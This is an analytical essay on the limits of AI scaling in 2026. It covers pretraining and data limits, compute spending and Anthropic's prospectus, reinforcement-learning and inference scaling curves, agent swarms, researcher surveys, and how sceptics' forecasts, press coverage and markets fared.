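A developer with plenty of chips can get more from the same text by training several models and averaging their predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examined how low the loss could go with fixed data and unlimited compute. Its method is to train copies of a model that differ only in their random starting point and the order of the data. A group of these copies can outperform a single model with the same total number of parameters, and the advantage remains as that total approaches infinity.

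The 2026 experiments support this. Four models together had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model twice as wide, for the same training compute. The Chinchilla formula gives a smaller drop, 0.123, for a hundredfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's scale, though the models and text differ too much for a direct comparison. Averaging cancels the errors on which the models differ but not the errors they share, so there is also a limit to how far this method can lower the loss.

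Epoch AI estimates that images and video might add about as much training data as all the text on the web, but nobody knows how much a model learns about language from pictures.

Synthetic data, meaning training material that AI produces, could in principle remove the limit on training data. The best argument for it is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A model can write many programs, test them, and keep those that work. In Epoch AI's rough calculation, a developer could have one model reason step by step to produce the training data for a model ten times larger. Producing the data would take about as much compute as training on it, so the total compute would double. DeepMind had already used about 100 times more compute generating games for AlphaGo Zero than training the network on them.

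In 2024 Epoch AI considered training on AI-generated data too speculative to include in its forecast. Nobody had shown that it worked for pretraining at the largest scale, and a model that trains too heavily on AI output may get worse. If the checks used to filter that output are imperfect, generating more of it eventually stops improving the data. This is least of a problem for code and mathematics, where a computer can do the checking.

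### Who is paying, and how much?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investment in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
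| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

These totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but leave out many other companies' spending on AI data centres. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centres, not because it was short of money.

Anthropic mostly rents its computing power under long-term commitments, and published totals for these range from $518 billion to $807 billion. The lowest total comes from Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which drew on a confidential prospectus in September. Anthropic must pay about $414 billion of it in nearly all circumstances: $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31.4 billion to Microsoft and $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with Broadcom. Most of the rest was up to $84.5 billion for xAI's computing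 power, which Anthropic could largely cancel with 90 days' notice.

UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* cited a Fortune count that combined $417 billion of signed agreements with $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity reserved for later years. By then the agreements with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. The highest figure, from MarketWatch, includes potential spending as well as firm commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating it as a fixed debt and notes that Anthropic redacted its own total from the public filing.

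Adding any of these totals to the cloud companies' capital spending would count the same machines twice, because Amazon buys servers and Anthropic pays to use them.

Anthropic can afford its bills today. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts its compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts its revenue for that quarter at $16.8 billion and its cash at $131 billion. But Anthropic has committed to future spending on the assumption that it will grow much more. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once delivered, roughly one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

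Forecasters disagree about whether finance is already the main constraint. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued, based on Anthropic's expansion, that it probably isn't the immediate constraint. But an article in The Information about a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips reported that capital was becoming the main bottleneck. Both could be right, since a leading developer can raise money more easily than the smaller firms that build for it. The largest companies' finances are also under strain. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at the four cloud companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would need to borrow or draw on savings to keep increasing that spending.

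### How long could fourfold growth last?

If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will quickly use up any fixed supply. After 2030, developers can't count on another switch to simpler arithmetic or on much longer runs, so the main remaining saving on power would come from chips, which have become 28 per cent more efficient each year. The power for one run would then have to grow 3.1-fold a year. Epoch AI expects the AI industry's capital investment to be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, or about 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Chips give about 30 per cent more computing power per dollar each year, so once developers can no longer take a larger share of the industry's chips, spending would also have to grow 3.1-fold a year. The table ignores growth in the economy and the electricity supply.

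| Input | Starting point | Ceiling | Years until it is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for one run | 6 GW in 2030 | 45 GW, the most Epoch AI thought one developer could assemble by 2030 | 1.8 |
| Power for one run | 6 GW in 2030 | 477 GW, average US generation in 2023 | 3.8 |
| Capital spending | 1% of world output in 2027 | 10% of world output | 2.0 |
| Capital spending | 1% of world output in 2027 | All world output | 4.1 |
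| Compute, limited by delay | 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 | 3 × 10^30 FLOP | 2.0 |
| Compute, limited by delay | 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 | 10^32 FLOP | 4.5 |

If computing power grows fourfold a year, raising a limit tenfold allows only about two more years of growth. Errors in the estimates therefore matter less than they seem to, and no plausible discovery of extra power or money would sustain that rate for decades. Spending is the limit developers will reach first. They can delay reaching it by taking computing power from other users, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples each year, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI argues that growth at the old rate would then be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the whole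 economy.

Compute would keep growing after reaching these ceilings, but more slowly. If the power for a training run stopped rising but chips kept improving by 28 per cent a year, a hundredfold increase in compute, enough to roughly halve the reducible loss, would take about 19 years instead of a little over three. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so scaling that recently took about six years would take 20 to 25. Better algorithms could make up part of the difference.

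OpenAI in 2018, Amodei in 2023 and Altman in 2024 had all mentioned some of these limits in public, but Anthropic was much more explicit with investors in 2026. Its prospectus stated that demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", and listed among its risks possible chip shortages and power connections delayed by permits and lawsuits. A company that sells shares can be sued for leaving out a known risk, which is probably why these limits get more space in the prospectus than they did in the essays and podcasts.

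## Do reinforcement learning and longer thinking scale without limit?

Developers who run short of text or money for bigger pretraining runs can instead use computing power to train a base model further with reinforcement learning and to let the finished model write more before it answers. When Huang and Altman said after late 2024 that scaling continued, they were referring in large part to these two methods. Researchers have measured the gains from both, and in each case the gains eventually shrink as compute grows.

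### What the o1 charts showed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, the company's first reasoning model, with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. One chart plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used for thinking. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line on both charts.

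Both horizontal axes were logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them. Ord worked out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that each axis covered roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, extra thinking raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, and extra training raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. Each tenfold increase in thinking therefore added about 30 points, and the logarithmic axis again hides the shrinking returns, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns. The line also has to flatten, because another 30 points would take accuracy from 80 to 110 per cent.

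OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time differ substantially from those on pretraining, and that it was still investigating them. It didn't claim that the trend would continue indefinitely.

The extra thinking was slow and expensive from the start. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reported that o1 needed 70 hours for 400 visual puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes. On the same family of puzzles, versions of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 76 to 88 per cent, against 25 to 32 per cent for the released o1. But OpenAI had tuned o3 for this test and never showed the two models at the same cost. According to Forethought, the strongest version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Forethought expected the price to fall a thousandfold in about five years. At the 17-fold yearly fall that Lu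 took from the AI Index, that would take about two and a half years.

### Asking the same question many times

A developer can also raise accuracy by giving a model the same problem again and again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance of a right answer on each attempt, is 5 per cent, ten attempts give a 40 per cent chance of at least one right answer, and 50 attempts give 92 per cent. When p is small, reaching a 90 per cent chance takes about 2.3/p attempts, so a problem with a tenth of the success rate takes ten times as many.

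Now suppose a test has four problems, which the model solves on 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent of its attempts.

| Attempts at each problem | Average number of problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 |

From ten attempts onwards, making ten times as many attempts solves about one more problem. With attempts on a logarithmic axis, the results form a nearly straight line, much like OpenAI's, although the model hasn't become any better at the problems. Forethought found the same shape in the results of *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), which ran models up to thousands of times on each problem. Forethought guessed that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI's charts can't show how much better.

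The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but to use the correct answer, a person or program has to identify it among the attempts. A program can do this by running code against tests or checking a formal proof, but most questions have no such checker.

One substitute is to take the most common answer from many attempts. On AIME, this raised o1's score from 74 per cent with one attempt to 83 per cent with 64. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it raised the score only from 77.3 to 78.0 per cent. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, more attempts make that answer more likely to win. OpenAI raised the AIME score to 93 per cent by training a separate scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts.

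OpenAI's programming results show how much a model's score depends on the way its answers are checked. The company tested a version of o1 on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, allowing 50 submissions per problem. Submissions chosen at random would have earned 156 points on average, while those chosen using tests and a scoring function earned 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without selecting among its answers first. The competition's grader picked out the best ones instead, and few customers have a comparable grader.

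### The ceiling in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses a checker during training instead of afterwards. In a typical method, the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the tokens in the better-than-average attempts more likely and those in the others less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, no attempt is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts gets at least one success in a group of 16 less than 2 per cent of the time, so it learns very slowly from problems it rarely solves.

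Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large systematic study of how this training scales. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems to measure progress and fitted this curve:

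R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is that share before training, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The S-shaped curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, then becomes nearly flat. For the team's final recipe, ScaleRL, the ceiling was 0.61, and B was about 2 in one set of comparisons. At that value of B, the gains run out quickly.

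| Compute relative to the halfway point | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| One half | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |

Some choices raised the ceiling, while others mainly changed how fast the model approached it.

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Much larger model | Higher ceiling; it passed the small model's performance with a sixth of the compute |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | Slower start, higher ceiling |
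| More problems per update | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More exact arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early recipe |
| A different formula for the training objective | Higher ceiling in an early recipe |
| How the training program averages and rescales scores | Mainly speed |
| Generating attempts and training at the same time | Mainly speed |

The division is not exact. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the final recipe, most removals slowed the training but barely changed the ceiling. Some recipes that looked better at small budgets fell behind at large ones, which is a problem for developers who can only run small tests.

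The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. That is a real forecast, but it extrapolates by a factor of two, whereas Marin's pretraining forecast covered a factor of 300. A success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so there had to be a ceiling, but the experiment shows that it can be far lower than that.

The ceiling also applies to only one model and one set of problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (a 2024 survey, since updated) identifies model size as the most effective of the four things the team scaled. A developer who reaches the ceiling can therefore raise it with a bigger base model, but must pay for pretraining again.

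### Ord's million

Ord's essay gives the most pessimistic estimate of how much compute reinforcement learning needs. In the o1 charts, a tenfold increase in training compute raises accuracy half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking compute, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Matching the gain from 100 times more thinking therefore takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate. Across o1 and o3, about 10,000 times more training compute raised accuracy on another version of AIME from 26 to 88 per cent.

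He then compares this with pretraining, where each jump between successive models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching such a jump through longer thinking alone takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. Doubling the number of tenfold steps, from three to six, gives a million times the reinforcement learning compute for the same jump.

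Ord attributes the inefficiency to how little the model learns from each attempt. Pretraining supplies the right answer for every token, while in reinforcement learning a model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score. He estimates that reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does.

The early gains were still cheap because developers started out spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, o1's reinforcement learning added 1 per cent to the cost of pretraining. For o3, ten times as much reinforcement learning added 10 per cent, so the total cost rose by only 9 per cent. Once a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that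 its rivals were close. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase before cheap scaling ended.

The arithmetic about the total cost is hard to dispute. Ord's million-fold estimate is much less certain because he combined rough conversion rates, one of which he read from charts without numbers. If 100 times as much thinking were enough to match a GPT-sized jump, the same reasoning would give a 10,000-fold estimate.

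His estimate also holds the method fixed, and Khatri and colleagues showed how much the method matters. On their curve, going from a fifth to four-fifths of the possible gain takes only four times the compute. That figure describes a single recipe, and OpenAI's exam scores may behave differently, but it is so far below 10,000 that the slope of the o1 chart can't apply to all reinforcement learning. Developers also have good reason to look for training methods that learn more from each attempt.

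Models improved quickly in 2026, but this doesn't settle whether Ord was right. OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling again that year, so some of the gains may have come from pretraining. The leading companies don't publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether they found a more efficient way to scale it or got their gains elsewhere.

### Did progress come from higher running costs?

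Ord thinks reinforcement learning helped mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer chains of thought. In one early comparison, the trained model did somewhat better than its base model at the same length, and much better once it wrote about 30 times as much. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but pays for thinking on every request. In the abstract of his preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord predicts that most further gains from this approach will need orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens. If he is right, some recent progress shows only what AI can do when somebody pays a great deal for each answer.

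Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that a growing bill can be harmless when the tasks are also getting larger. If an AI spends $5 on a job that a person would do for $100, and its successor spends $50 on a job that a person would do for $1,000, the bill has grown tenfold but the AI still costs 5 per cent as much as the person. It is more worrying if the successor spends $50 on the original $100 job, because a developer can't repeat that increase many times before the person is cheaper.

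Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the harmless kind, with exceptions that probably include the methods behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the charts that illustrate it use invented data. A reader commenting on the post suggested, as a test, checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

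Redwood Research also expects returns to worsen once a model works near the limit of its ability. It suggests that in fields where work is easy to check, a model might need eight times the compute to complete tasks twice as long. Each doubling of task length would then quadruple the AI's cost relative to a person's, so an AI that began at 1 per cent of the human cost would match it after slightly more than three doublings.

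Some evidence from 2026 favours Redwood's view. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the model cost 40 per cent less to run on typical work than Opus 5, its weaker predecessor. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) described one customer's test in which Opus 5.5 audited and repaired a 200,000-line codebase in under three hours, while Opus 5 took more than 20 hours and used 2.5 times as many tokens. Deloitte Consulting reported that Opus 5.5 caught 72 per cent of known bugs at its lowest effort setting, compared with 56 per cent for Opus 5 at high effort.

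Anthropic had an interest in publicising favourable tests, and a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish what drove two years of progress. But if customers get better work from fewer tokens, something other than longer thinking must have contributed to the improvement. On this evidence, higher running costs explain part of the jump to the first reasoning models but are a poor general explanation of later progress.

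### Many agents at once

In 2026 developers began to use inference compute to run swarms, groups of AI agents that divide up a task and exchange messages. Some OpenAI researchers and outsiders on X called this a new scaling law, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*.

Agents that communicate can do better than the same number working separately, because one that finds something useful can share it while the others are still working. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents a shared directory and no fixed roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team did as well as four times as many agents working alone, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Four agents working together also compressed a program for recognising handwritten digits to 1,957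 bytes, compared with 2,461 bytes for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best single agent's.

A fourfold advantage doesn't by itself remove diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in the number of separate agents adds the same number of points, a team that performs as well as four times as many separate agents scores a fixed amount higher but gains no more from each tenfold increase. The advantage grew with team size, so larger teams gained somewhat more than this, but the largest had only 33 agents and solved about 8 per cent of the tasks. Park and colleagues also found that separate agents may do better when compute is scarce or when the agents have no clear measure of progress.

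Naam argues that the gains fade fast. He describes many results on longer thinking as roughly logarithmic, meaning that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the input by the same factor. Some results on parallel agents are worse, because each such multiplication produces a smaller gain than the last. Forecasts of runaway AI progress assume much higher returns. In a 2026 model, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the research effort speeds up software progress about 2.6 times.

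Naam also notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because experiments need their own chips, and a chip shortage would limit the number of experiments however good the agents were.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 support him more directly. Understanding AI reports that going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mostly made the work faster.

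### What the mathematics results add

In September 2026 OpenAI used a swarm of AI agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Whether this can happen was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, and another model then formalised the proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs. HotNews.ro's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă de matematică* put the cost at about $10 million at current prices.

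Any limit on these methods therefore lies beyond a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Noam Brown of OpenAI gave most of the credit to the underlying model and less than 10 per cent to the multi-agent approach. He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried because such runs cost so much.

Ord has estimated how well swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol divide their work, using a parameter that is 1 when a task splits perfectly and 0 when extra agents add nothing. He puts it between 0.5 and 0.7, about the same as for human teams. If speed grows as the number of agents raised to that power, 10,000 agents work 100 to 630 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed between one and six years for the proof, while the swarm used about 100 years of combined agent time. The calculation extrapolates from one model to another and to a very large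 group, but it shows how a swarm can use much more agent time than a single agent and still be worth running because it finishes sooner.

OpenAI's results a few weeks later needed much less compute. Mowshowitz's *AI #189* reported that the company had solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average budget of three hours of its Pro-level compute per question. These results are hard to reconcile with a low ceiling, but they don't provide a scaling curve, because they don't show how many of the other 410 problems could be solved with 30 or 300 hours of compute.

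Mathematics is also the field where a computer can most reliably check whether an attempt has succeeded. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* described a 12-week experiment in which 936 agents chose their own research questions within broad themes. Their papers scored higher than human ones for rigour and clarity, but only 20 per cent introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 per cent of the human papers. At the agents' journal, running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers missed when they read only the text. More agents can produce more ideas, but nobody has a way to check automatically whether an idea is worth pursuing.

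### Does any of this support a no-limit claim?

Repeated sampling does scale without limit in a literal sense. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with enough attempts and a perfect checker it would eventually write any proof short enough for it to produce. The number of attempts needed makes this useless in practice. If the model's loss on a particular 1,000-token proof averages 0.1 per token, its chance of writing that proof in one attempt is e^(−100), or about 4 in 10^44. At a loss of 0.01, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Most theorems have many acceptable proofs, so the chance of finding one of them is higher, but extra attempts are still a poor substitute for a better model.

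The curves for reinforcement learning are evidence against the claim of unlimited scaling when the model and set of problems are fixed. The evidence on parallel agents is too limited to support the claim, since published comparisons stop at about 100 agents and already show shrinking gains.

A developer could answer that the ceilings keep rising. Larger models and longer answers raised them in Khatri's experiments, and the mathematics that models can do in 2026 would have been far beyond o1. This is the most plausible form of the claim, but it depends on models and methods that don't exist yet. None of these curves shows how high the next ceiling will be or what it will cost to reach.

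## How have researchers, the press, investors and governments received the claims?

Most AI researchers who have answered surveys doubt that scaling will be enough to produce human-level AI. Investors have still paid for ever larger data centres, and lawmakers in Europe and America have used training compute to decide which models need extra rules. These positions are largely compatible because the groups have often judged different claims. Researchers who doubt that scaling will lead to human-level AI can still expect the next model to have a lower loss, and investors can profit from models that fall well short of human level.

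### What researchers told the surveys

The most widely quoted figure comes from a survey for a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society. Asked whether "scaling up" current AI approaches would lead to AGI, 76 per cent of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 475 people took part in the survey, and 24 experienced researchers examined 17 topics for the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* gives the respondents' backgrounds as 67 per cent academic and 19 per cent corporate.

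The 76 per cent probably refers to fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31 per cent answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and AAAI warned about self-selection in that section. The percentages for the ethics topic are consistent with about 160 respondents. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, roughly 120 people expressed the doubt. A random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the majority is clear among those who answered. But people who choose to answer questions about AGI may have stronger views on it than their colleagues.

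The question was also about whether scaling is enough to reach AGI, which is much more than most developers had promised. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still accept every curve that Kaplan and colleagues measured. The question covered all current approaches, although The Decoder's headline narrowed it to language models. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, went beyond the question by calling the investment a "dead end", since data centres can earn money without producing AGI.

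Academics have a stake in the answer too. AAAI noted that the scale and cost of the leading models keep universities from developing them, and asked whether scale might start to matter less. If it did, academics would have more to contribute. Their stake is no better a reason to dismiss their opinion than Altman's funding round was to dismiss his.

An earlier survey suggests that belief in scaling was less common than language researchers thought. In mid-2022, around the time of de Freitas's "The Game is Over", Julian Michael and colleagues asked them whether existing methods, scaled up with any resources available this century, could solve practically every important problem in their field. Only 17 per cent agreed, but respondents had guessed that 47 per cent would.

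### How the sceptics' forecasts have fared

Gary Marcus has made more checkable forecasts than most critics. In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that making models larger would not make them reliable and that AI also needed explicit symbols. The title turned out to be a poor forecast of overall progress. GPT-4 came out a year later, and by 2026 OpenAI's models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

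His complaint about reliability has lasted longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) said that AI systems still invented citations and that adding irrelevant information to a mathematics problem could make them do much worse on it.

| Sceptic | Date | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | March 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Wrong about progress overall; partly right about reliability |
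| Marcus | December 2022 | GPT-4 will impress people but still make things up and reason unreliably | Right |
| Marcus | Early 2024 | Several models at GPT-4's level that year, a price war and no huge advance | Mostly right, though o1 was a large advance in mathematics |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | June 2024 | Commercial pressure will favour smaller, cheaper models | Right for about two years; less clear in 2026 |
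| Marcus | December 2024 | AI will not manage eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |

Marcus made the last forecast as a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The tasks range from following a new film to making Nobel-quality discoveries with little human help. One is converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. OpenAI has done this for its Navier–Stokes proof, but the bet concerns proofs in general, and Brundage needs seven more tasks to win.

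Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case in "AI scaling myths" in June 2024. They pointed out that scaling laws predict loss, not abilities, that good training text was running short, and that customers wanted cheaper models. They saw almost no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. Their forecast about model size held up well. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within months, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute. In December 2024, when many commentators were saying scaling was dead, they and Benedikt Ströbl called this premature and advised readers not to defer to industry insiders, who had changed their story very quickly. Their judgement was better than Sutskever's, given how steeply OpenAI's loss fell in 2026.

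In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor moved to a position that doesn't depend on AI progress levelling off. They argued that even if AI improves quickly, businesses and institutions will take decades to reorganise around it. Rapid economic change could refute that claim, but a higher score from a new model couldn't.

Others object to the idea behind the slogan. In their 2023 review of whether language models understand anything, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute used "Scale is all you need" to describe the outlook of one side in a divided field. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches at Yale, borrows the phrase to argue that AI companies also assume intelligence is all you need. He thinks AI does best where feedback is quick and clear, as in mathematics and coding, whereas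 cancer research needs experiments on living things, which take years however clever the researcher is. If experiments and trials take up 80 per cent of the time needed to develop a drug, doing all the thinking instantly would cut that time by only a fifth.

Mukunda acknowledges that Amodei made a similar point in 2024, when he asked how much each increase in intelligence helps and what else then limits progress. They differ mainly over how large the benefit would be. Amodei thought AI might compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, which would require most of the experiments involved to become faster, unnecessary or easier to run in parallel.

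Defenders of scaling reply that critics have repeatedly and wrongly announced a plateau. AI made large advances after Marcus's essay in 2022, after the reports of November 2024 and after Sutskever declared the age of scaling over in 2025. This is a fair criticism of anyone who predicted that AI would stop improving, but it is weaker against people who predicted that larger pretraining runs would stop being the main source of improvement, since they were right for about two years.

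Some sceptics predict that growth will end but give no date. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that every exponential curve eventually flattens into an S-curve. Developers can start a new S-curve when an old one flattens, but he says the whole series must eventually flatten too. He concedes that this might take longer than humanity lasts. He is surely right that growth must end, but without a date his forecast is as hard to test as Altman's claim that "there is no wall", and no more useful for planning.

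### Three rounds of press coverage

In November 2024 journalists wrote about models that the public could not try. They relied on accounts from a handful of unnamed employees, so readers had to trust both the sources and the reporters' interpretation of what counted as disappointing.

After GPT-5's release in August 2025, many users found it less impressive than advertised. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. The disappointment came partly from the model's name, which led people to compare its improvement with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although OpenAI had released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 3 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than o3, which was less than four months older. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a gain of about 4 points would have been normal. GPT-5's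 gain was only slightly below that fast trend, so it was a poor reason to conclude that progress had leveled off.

By late 2026 few journalists were asking whether AI had stopped improving. Frank Landymore, whose 2025 article was about a dead end, was now reporting that Altman feared AI was progressing too fast. He was relaying other people's views in both articles, so the contrast shows how much the news had changed in under two years. Sceptical coverage had turned to business. Romero opened his October article with "Anthropic might be screwed" and then discussed its revenue, and SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic’s prospectus* (2026) argued that AI companies' costs per unit would rise as they grew.

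In all three rounds, reporters drew a conclusion about scaling as a whole from one event (a leak, a launch, a share sale), even though none of these events included a measurement of how loss or ability changed with compute.

### Nvidia, DeepSeek and the price of chips

The sharpest market reaction came on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as o1. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million in chip time, not counting earlier experiments.

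Investors who sold reasoned that if a good model needs so little computing power, developers will buy fewer chips. This judgement about demand could have been correct even if every scaling law held. But under those laws, a developer with more efficient methods can train the same model for less money or a better one for the same money. It will choose the better model if customers will pay for the difference.

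Amodei made this argument within days. He wrote that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the usual yearly improvement in efficiency, and that companies had always put such savings into training stronger models. Chip buyers behaved as he said they would, and by July 2025 Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, well above its value before the fall. Nvidia's recovery was not evidence that the extra spending had bought proportionate gains in ability, and OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time.

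By 2026 investors worried about who would keep the profits. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that Anthropic's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October. The company's quarterly growth had slowed, and freely downloadable models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Morningstar found that the price of processing text with AI had dropped 97 per cent since the end of 2024. Such a drop benefits customers and suggests rapid technical progress, but it can ruin a seller whose rivals make the same progress.

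### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. American law protects listed companies from some lawsuits over honest forecasts that prove wrong, but not for forecasts made in an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to promise less there than its leaders do in interviews.

International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the company's caution about revenue: "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates." Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that quarterly revenue rose 30-fold in five quarters, from $376 million to $11.6 billion. That rate would be almost impossible to sustain, since another five quarters of it would bring revenue to about $350 billion a quarter.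 Growth had already slowed by the time of the filing. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) cites the analyst Henry Blodget's calculation that monthly growth fell from 88 per cent in February to 4 per cent in September. At 4 per cent a month, revenue would rise 60 per cent in a year, which is fast for most companies but far slower than the fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs.

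Anthropic was bolder about AI as a whole. It cited an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI would add $22.5 trillion to the world economy through 2031 and said this was probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Spread over six years, that is roughly 3 per cent of annual world output.

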